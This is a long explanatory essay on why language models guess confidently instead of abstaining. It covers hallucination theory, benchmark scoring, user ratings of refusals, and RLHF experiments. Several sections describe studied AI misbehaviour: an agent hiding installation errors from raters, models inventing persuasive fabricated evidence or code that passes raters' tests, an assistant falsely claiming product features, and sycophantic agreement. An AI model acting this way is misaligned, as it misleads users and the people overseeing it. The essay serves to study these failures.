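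Analysts also have fewer results to learn from. Those in Hong and Kubik's data followed about nine companies a year on average. An analyst who claims to be 80% sure of each annual forecast but is right only 60% of the time will still get at least six of nine right almost half the time, if the results are independent. Her first year may well give her no reason to doubt herself. An equally overconfident weather forecaster who makes 365 daily forecasts would get about 219 right instead of the 292 she had claimed, which is hard to miss.

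National Affairs' *Bias Training* quotes the abstract of a study of baseball umpires and of finance chiefs who predicted stock returns. Even clear feedback that they had been wrong could make experts overly precise, apparently because it threatened their identity as experts.

Forecasting tournaments, which Tetlock later helped to run, reward accuracy by scoring people on many questions. With the Brier score, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.27 if she says 95%. Stating her true belief therefore gives her the best expected score, but it may not be her best strategy if she cares only about finishing first. In a theoretical paper that LeCompte summarises, Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that forecasters who compete on relative performance have good reason to state extreme probabilities.

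Overconfident people don't always lose standing when they are exposed. In *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013), group members learned how good their overconfident colleagues were at a task and still viewed them positively. In experiments by Tenney and by Sah, confident people did lose credibility once others learned of their mistakes. Both findings may hold because Kennedy and her colleagues studied status, and a group may stop trusting someone's estimates but still want that person in charge.

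### Which conditions carry over to AI answers

Two conditions that help overconfident experts also apply to many AI answers. Users often don't learn whether an answer was right, or learn only long after rating it, and they choose between answers by the impression each one makes. Companies compete for users, much as Radzevick and Moore's advisers competed for customers. If people prefer answers that sound sure, training a chatbot on their preferences can make it sound more confident, as competition did with the advisers.

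Luck matters less for AI models than for human experts. A pundit can keep a reputation for years because of one correct prediction, but a single model answers millions of people, so its lucky and unlucky answers largely average out. Its record is also much easier to measure. If a tenants' organisation checked 50 answers from a lawyer and found 80% correct, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. With 10,000 answers from a chatbot, it would be less than one point. Researchers can also put the same questions to rival models, a test few human experts would agree to take.

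But those 10,000 answers need reliable reference labels, which are expensive in law and medicine and may not exist for open-ended advice. A chatbot's record also goes out of date when its developer replaces the model, sometimes within months, while a lawyer can build a record over a career.

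## Why training and grading favour a guess over "I don't know"

Developers compare language models on automatic tests, most of which give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model that admits ignorance can lose out to one that guesses before any user sees its answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that such tests help *hallucinations*, or plausible false statements, persist. They also argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, makes some hallucinations hard to avoid in the first place. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

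"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of its authors, as an example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all in the wrong season.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Pretraining would lead to some false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones, picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test because it assigns every statement a probability of writing it. If there are E possible false statements, the model counts as accepting a statement when that probability is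 above 1/E. The researchers then prove that

share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements it misjudges − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), is the difference between the training text and the model's own writing in the share made up of statements above the 1/E threshold.

The proof covers two kinds of misjudgment. If the model accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a fairly high probability, so it will sometimes write the statement. If it rejects true statements, those statements still make up a share of the training text. When δ is small, about the same share of the model's own writing must fall below the threshold. Most of that share must be false, because there are only V true statements and each has a probability of at most 1/E, too little to fill it. The factor of two comes from true and false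 statements each making up half the test.

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date along with the false ones and misjudges half the test. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid reply, V/E is 2/364, and δ is zero. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore about 99.5%. Its error rate would be 364/365, or 99.7%.

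The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to make models err more. The bound is informative only if V/E and δ are small. On a true-or-false question, with one false answer for every true one, V/E is 1 and the bound falls to zero or below, so they prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. They expect δ to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

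A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the bound, but only because it would imitate its training text very poorly and so have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable for models fresh from pretraining, but not for finished chatbots.

#### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face a question like the one about the birthday, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If one in five of the birthdays mentioned in the training text appears there exactly once, the method gives a chance of about 20% that the next birthday question concerns someone the text never mentioned. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only guess, and it will nearly always be wrong. They conclude that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

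The errors in this argument concern birthdays missing from the training text, not those it mentions once. A model could reproduce every birthday in the text correctly and still reach this error rate. The argument also assumes that people ask about each birthday in proportion to how often the text mentions it.

The 20% is also approximate. The full theorem subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this term lowers the guaranteed error rate by about 12 percentage points, to about 8%. With 100 million, the guaranteed rate is about 18%.

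The theory fits some familiar failures better than others. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears many times in the training text. But they have often invented books and articles, which the theory explains less well because real publications are usually mentioned more than once. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor to the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less well than databases do. Rarity also doesn't explain counting mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly found one.

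The mathematics also doesn't establish what makes a statement true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a fact as anything that could appear in the training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was correct. The 2025 paper instead starts from a set of valid statements but doesn't specify how to decide what belongs in it. The tenant's 30-day limit is correct in some places and wrong in others, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover errors that depend on information missing from the prompt.

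### How tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the test questions developers use to compare models, discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday.

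"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

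Kalai and colleagues propose keeping one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining, but subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. The examiner chooses t, the confidence a model should have before it answers. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and t is 0.75, so that an error costs three points. Under the usual rule the guess earns an average of 0.6 points. Under the new one it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, and the model does better to abstain.

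| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual rule) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 paper lists a penalty of two points for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives three, as does the *Nature* paper.

The American SAT once penalised wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have too. Kalai and colleagues build on this idea by suggesting that the question itself state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely when there is none and hold back when it is high. They also suggest changing the popular benchmarks instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests, which developers can ignore.

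### Error and abstention rates on factual tests

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, records abstentions separately from errors. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right and as few wrong as possible. But people often quote only the share of right answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, shows what accuracy scores leave out. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. When the newer model did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

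This comparison shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. It doesn't show that grading caused o4-mini to guess, because OpenAI chose the pair as an illustration and the two models differ in many other ways.

The *Nature* paper reports a more direct test on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for accuracy minus errors.

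| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's errors by about two thirds, but it would have lowered the model's position in any ranking by accuracy, so a developer who cares about such rankings has a reason not to use it.

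When the researchers added the scoring rule to each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. But with no penalty, the models never abstained and instead picked the better of their two answers, so that gain in accuracy came from a different procedure than the one that had cut errors.

#### Results from 2026

A newer benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already subtracts a point for each wrong answer. It tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer adds a point and an abstention counts as zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, the highest score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By September 2026 the best score was 44, for GPT-6 Astra, according to the *AA-Omniscience* results page of Artificial Analysis, the company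 that runs the test.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) drops questions that had become too easy and puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but scores only 46 because it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no answer or only a partial one to more than a third. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Gemini would lead by roughly 45 to 2. Which model is better therefore depends heavily on how much an error harms the person asking.

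The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69%, although it was wrong on only 22% of the questions. The lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can achieve a rate that low by abstaining on almost everything it doesn't know, even if it knows very little.

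These scores show that some developers now produce models that abstain often and still answer many questions correctly. They don't show whether the developers were responding to the new scoring, customer complaints or something else.

### How users rate abstention

A benchmark checks answers against a key, so a guess earns points only when it is right. The tenant can't check answers this way, so a guess may please her even if it is almost certainly wrong. But she can also reward an honest "I don't know", which most benchmarks don't do.

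In the preprint *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people rate right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Each of 599 participants in the United States saw replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Some participants saw only answers, half of them right and half wrong. For others, two or four of the replies were refusals, which read "I'm unable to answer that question", either alone or with a brief reason (a lack of relevant information or conflicting information).

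Users were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals. The reported averages imply satisfaction scores of about 3.75 for right answers and 3.0 for wrong ones. Refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2. Giving a reason raised this score to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but when there were four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

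People were much more satisfied with wrong answers than with a refusal, even though they rated the wrong answers about 0.8 points out of 5 less accurate than right ones.

If these ratings are rescaled so that a right answer scores 1 and a refusal with a reason, at its highest rating, scores 0, a wrong answer scores about +0.6. It would score 0 under the usual benchmark rule and −3 under the proposed rule with a threshold of 0.75. Training a model only to maximise these satisfaction ratings would always favour answering over refusing, even when the answer was certain to be wrong.

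Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusing sometimes made a model's other answers more believable. Participants thought the answers were about equally accurate whether or not the system sometimes refused. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower with two explained refusals than with none (3.21 against 3.38), although the difference only just reached statistical significance.

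The wording of the refusals probably made them less popular, because they offered no partial answer and suggested nowhere else to look. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, cites a study in which people generally preferred refusals that diverted them to something else. Every question also had a known answer, so each refusal was a failure to help. People might think better of a model that declined to answer a question with no known answer, such as what house prices will be next year. Asking people how satisfied they are with "the AI's answer" also puts a reply without one at a disadvantage.

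More importantly, the participants had not asked the questions themselves and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. The tenant might give "I don't know" one star on the day she asks and five stars after a friend has lost money by following a made-up deadline. Nahar and colleagues measured only the first reaction. A better test would let people ask their own questions, randomly give them a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, and collect ratings both immediately and in hindsight. Leaderboard data could also help if someone picked out the abstentions and checked the competing answers. Arena's accuracy score never counts an abstention as a loss, but that doesn't show how voters treat abstentions.

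### When a guess is more useful

Some abstention is unhelpful. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 57% of those it could have answered. On SimpleQA, the newer OpenAI model became more accurate than o4-mini when the researchers stated in the question that errors carried no penalty, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly.

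The proposed scoring discourages this kind of evasion. With a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 90% sure but abstains gives up an average of 0.6 points (0.9 − 0.1 × 3), as much as the model in the earlier example loses by guessing when it is 60% sure.

But many users would most like a guess with its odds, which a choice between answering and abstaining leaves out. Suppose, as before, that the tenant's chatbot gives 30 days a probability of 45% and 21 days 35%. With a threshold of 0.75, it should not name either. Yet "it's probably 21 or 30 days, so check before day 21" would include the right answer 80% of the time and tell her what to do. Most benchmarks would mark it wrong or give it no credit. Kalai and colleagues accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, and that hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking questions are other ways to express uncertainty.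 A score for stated probabilities, such as the Brier score used for forecasters, could reward hedging.

No single confidence threshold suits every question. The *Nature* paper contrasts an invented meaning for an acronym, which may do little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question solves this for a benchmark, but the researchers concede that users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A model could learn to abstain only when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

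### Whether new scoring would be enough

OpenAI's blog post calls the change in scoring "a straightforward fix", but getting developers to adopt it may be harder than the arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues quote a 2025 Stanford report which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction". A developer whose model leads on accuracy has little reason to promote a ranking in which it would come second. But by September 2026 Artificial Analysis had included AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in its general Intelligence Index, so a model's errors could lower its position on a headline ranking.

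Even universal adoption might not stop the guessing, because a model also has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. In the *Nature* experiment, the questions included the scoring rule, yet without the consistency check all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points. They would have done better by abstaining on every question. The researchers did not train any model under the new rule, so the experiment can't show how much training would reduce this overconfidence.

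Benchmarks are also only part of what shapes a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up optimising for benchmark scores when they choose data and training methods. That is plausible, but their theorem about guessing concerns the best way to take a test, not how companies develop models. Developers also train and select models on human approval. If users react like the participants in Nahar and colleagues' study, a model that abstains at the right moments could score highest on the revised benchmarks and still lose an A/B test to one that guesses.

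## Whether training on human approval makes models more convincing but no more accurate

Besides encouraging a model to guess, training on human approval might make its wrong guesses harder to recognise. This can happen in theory, and it reportedly did in the best-known experiment on the question. But three researchers later went through the experiment's code and found problems that change what it shows.

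### When raters see only part of the work

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what a model did and have to guess the rest. Standard RLHF treats their ratings as if they had seen everything, so it favours whatever looks best to them given their guesses.

Each piece of work has a true value and a value that the rater estimates. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. A model shows *deceptive inflation* compared with a reference model if both its average overestimation error and the rater's average estimate of its work are higher. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

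One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that installs software and keeps a log, which is all the rater sees. The agent can install the software normally or add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a failure with an error message −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user discovers it later. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it failed silently and a 90% chance that the agent never tried, which would be worth 0. The rater values such a log at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

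| | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Errors shown | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Errors hidden | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7 |

Training on these ratings would favour hiding errors, even though hiding them leaves the user worse off. This is deceptive inflation, because the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 2.7. The rater would prefer the agent that shows its errors only if she thought a silent log had more than an 83% chance of hiding a failure.

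Sceptical raters cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. An agent may print a long log that the user doesn't want, because the rater would otherwise assume it had skipped the job. The rater then underestimates the agent less, but the user gets a worse result.

The paper's main theorem applies when training favours a model that isn't truly the best and the best model isn't among those it favours. The favoured model must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose sensibly given what they believe. It describes the end point of ideal training, so it doesn't show how far a real chatbot has moved in that direction. The gap between the favoured model and the best one also disappears if raters know exactly how the model behaves. For example, a rater who knew that the agent always hid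 its errors would read a silent log as a failure.

### What Wen and colleagues did

Wen and colleagues tested whether a language model that learned to exploit its training score would fool people too. They tracked the score, whether the model's answers were correct, and how hurried raters judged them.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

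The researchers started with Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and first taught both models to imitate existing answers. They then applied PPO with three different training scores:

- A general reward model for reading, which learned from about 39,000 comparisons made by visitors to Chatbot Arena.
- A task-specific reward model for reading, which learned from about 8,500 human judgments of answers and the arguments for them.
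- A simple rule for programming, which rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

For programming, the researchers used a rule instead of a reward model because they had too few human judgments to train one. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Their judgments correlated more strongly with the rule's results (0.59) than with whether the programs were actually correct (0.49).

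For the main study, 35 people from the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers. They had the full passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who did badly or cheated in a practice round, so the remaining raters were probably better than average. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

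| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluation error, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors afterwards | 76% | 71% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that human evaluators judged correct, rose by up to 24.1 percentage points on reading tasks and by 18.3 on programming tasks.

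These figures also suggest that raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more lenient. If half the reading answers were right both before and after training, the changes in approval and error imply that with the general reward, raters accepted about 17 points more of the wrong answers but only about two points more of the right ones. With the task-specific reward, the same assumption implies that they accepted about 22 points more of the wrong answers and about ten points fewer of the right ones. Greater leniency would have raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

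An error rate of 58.5% is also higher than the 50% expected from random guessing. If half the answers were right, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. But if each answer was judged only once, the margin of error is at least six points, so the true rate could be close to 50%.

The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both cases. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

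### How the wrong answers became persuasive

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was more convincing after training. One question asked what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do, and both versions chose the option that publishers would gain funds. The untrained version argued loosely that publishers would save money. The trained version cited economic studies and figures, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated, but a rater agreed with the answer because of the statistics.

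The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, one argument switched from defending one option to defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, the model tended to argue for a single option throughout, sometimes with a subtle mistake about cause and effect. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so a rater who looked them up would have found them.

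In programming, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote before training, but could pass all three to five of the rater's tests after it. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%, yet the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer helper functions. Raters couldn't follow the logic, so they relied more on tests. Its programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

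As a check, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, this training rewarded choosing the right answer, not arguing well for it, so the explanations often left raters unsure. Greater accuracy may therefore do little to raise approval if the model can't show people why its answer is right.

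### What the critics found in the code

Wen and colleagues describe their method as a standard RLHF pipeline, and that claim gave the paper much of its importance. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute the claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary training has that effect.

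Neither reward model for the reading task was given the story. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real or whether the chosen option was right. It could only score how plausible the argument sounded. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the paper never discusses the omission.

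The model in training had a similar problem. The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and cut versions, and it classified about 86–88% of the cut stories as missing the information needed to answer the question. If the model could only guess at random on those questions, answering all the others correctly would have raised its accuracy from 50% to only 56% or 57%.

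When the critics reran the training, they first noticed that the models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The original model already chose B 88.5% of the time before RLHF began. A model that lacks the information to determine the answer does no worse by always picking B, as long as it can write a good argument for B.

On the programming task, the study's code truncated about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read. But about two thirds of the descriptions were intact, so missing information is a less convincing explanation here than on the reading task.

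#### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. Using roughly the original setup, they got the original pattern: the training score rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then made several changes:

- Both the reward model and the model in training received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2.
- The model had to reason before it answered, instead of answering first and arguing afterwards.
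- The reward model's prompt told it to judge correctness and to distrust any quotation that didn't match the story word for word.

With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy to just over 70%.

The post gives two starting figures for this gain and doesn't explain the difference. Its training curve rises from 36% to 70%, but its comparison of the model before and after PPO gives 49% and 72%, alongside about 52% and 50% for the original study. The 36% may be lower because the model sometimes ran out of space before giving an answer, which the post describes as a problem early in training. Unfinished answers would explain how a model could score below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. If that is the reason, part of the 34-point rise came from learning to finish answers, and the 23-point rise from 49% to 72% is the better estimate of the gain in reading ability.

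The critics also tried the new model and prompts with the old restrictions on access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, far below the result with full stories, so access mattered. But the model no longer showed reward hacking, which the post defines as a rising training score with falling accuracy.

This last result is hard to reconcile with the post's claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, because the text was missing again and the reward hacking didn't return. Either the newer model or the changed prompts must have made a difference, but the critics didn't test them separately. Under the critics' narrow definition of reward hacking, a model whose score rose while its accuracy stayed at 50% also wouldn't have counted, though it could still have become more persuasive.

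The critics did not rerun the human study, the task-specific reward model or the programming task. Each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They argue that the task-specific reward model has the same flaw because it was not given the story either. The inference is reasonable, but they have no result to confirm it.

### What survives the critique

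The original researchers replied that the restrictions were part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the article resembles a real rater in a hurry, who can't check every argument against a long text. They also said they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They conceded that the largest AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts, but expected many smaller ones to truncate them.

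The reply is more convincing as a defence of hiding the story from the reward model than of hiding it from the model in training. People often rate answers without the information needed to check them. If the tenant's thumbs-up became training data, the reward model would learn from someone who hadn't read the housing code. But even a rater with only three minutes can look up a quotation in the story, which this reward model couldn't do. Raters' haste also doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer questions about it, since a developer who wants a chatbot to summarise contracts will normally let it read them.

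The missing text may explain why the models developed in that way, but the measurements on people are still valid. The raters could see the whole passage, and they accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment therefore shows that training against a score assigned without any way to check facts can produce errors that convince people who could have checked them, though only in a hurry.

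The study doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the 24-point rise can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in commercial chatbots. The finding that correctness didn't improve on the reading task is even weaker evidence, because the model had so little chance to improve.

The missing text matters less for the programming result, but that result has other weaknesses. The training score came from a rule based on two easy tests, not from a model of human preferences. Learning to pass easy tests is almost the same as learning to fool people who check programs with easy tests, so the result is less surprising than it looks. Only ten people rated the programs, and the rise in their errors barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

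Nobody has shown that the corrected reading model was less persuasive when it was wrong, either. Suppose its remaining errors had become as convincing as those in the original study. Before training, it would have been wrong on 51% of questions, and people would have accepted about 47% of those errors, or 24% of all its answers. After training, it would have been wrong on 28%, and people would have accepted about 70% of those, or 20% of all its answers. Users would have accepted slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but the remaining errors would have been harder to catch.

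No later study appears to have repeated the part with human participants with the problems fixed. More generally, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies that describe models' misbehaviour in human terms need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. Fluri, one of the three critics, is a co-author.

### False claims from a model that had the facts

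In a later experiment, the model had the relevant information and the user didn't, which avoids one of these problems. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports the experiment, takes the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for statements made without regard to whether they are true.

Their main test is a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices. An AI assistant has a table of the products' features. For the cheapest product, the researchers set the table to show that it had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. They then recorded how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters:

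| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so the table supported about 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and about 39% afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

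Liang and colleagues also asked whether the model had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. They estimated its internal probability that the product had the feature by putting a multiple-choice question to it, and compared this with what it told the customer. Their "bullshit index" is

index = 1 − |correlation between internal probability and claim|

The index is close to 0 if the model's claims closely follow its internal probabilities and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that consistently lied would also score close to 0, because its claims would still depend on the truth, only in reverse. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the model still had the information but its claims depended on it less. A multiple-choice question is a rough way to measure what a model represents internally. But the table of claims supports the same conclusion,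 since the model claimed the feature for about two thirds of the products that lacked it according to its own data.

This is close to the situation Lang and colleagues describe. A satisfied customer who can't see the table rewards a false "yes" as readily as a true one. But the experiment tested only whether the assistant made more false claims, not whether each one became more convincing. The researchers also deliberately chose the cheapest product, because a customer would be happiest to hear that it had the feature. The assistant would have less to gain from a false claim if it had no bad news to give.

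The paper's other results are weaker evidence than the feature claims, for which the researchers had set the facts themselves. An AI judge labelled responses for empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risk. In the shop, all four became more common after RLHF, by 27 to 58 points. On a separate set of 2,400 scenarios, they rose by only about eight to ten points. People who labelled the same kinds of text barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge did match the majority view in 70–90% of cases.

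The trained models came from *RLHS* (2025), which also tested a remedy. Evaluators rated the assistant's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Models trained on these ratings led to better outcomes for users than models trained on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. Such a simulation is easy in the shop because the researchers know which screens are 8K, but simulating the tenant's dispute with her landlord would require already knowing that the limit was 21 days.

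## What happened when models were trained on ordinary users' feedback

The training experiments described so far mostly took their scores from paid raters, fixed rules or simulated customers. A paid rater usually judges the answer to someone else's question, follows written instructions and has nothing at stake. Ordinary users judge answers to their own questions, and nobody tells them what a thumbs-up should mean or pays them to check anything. They may also be hoping for a particular answer or be in a bad mood.

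Training on users' feedback also lets a model learn to answer different people differently, because users reveal their opinions and worries as they type. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average.

*Sycophancy* means telling users what they already believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. If the tenant had written, "My landlord has 30 days to return my deposit, right?", she would probably have liked "Yes, exactly" more than a correction. Agreement earns approval here, but unlike length or bold type, it depends on what the user believes. A tenant who thought the limit was 21 days would dislike being told it was 30.

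### Whether people reward agreement

Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. They then estimated how much each feature influenced people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

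The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability the model Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Sound can travel through a vacuum" was among the easiest and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space" among the hardest. For each misconception, a model wrote 4,096 paragraphs meant to agree with the mistaken user as persuasively as possible, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

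The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. The sycophantic answers were full paragraphs and the bare corrections only a few words, so this result is weak evidence of a preference for agreement itself. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but at the hardest level the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

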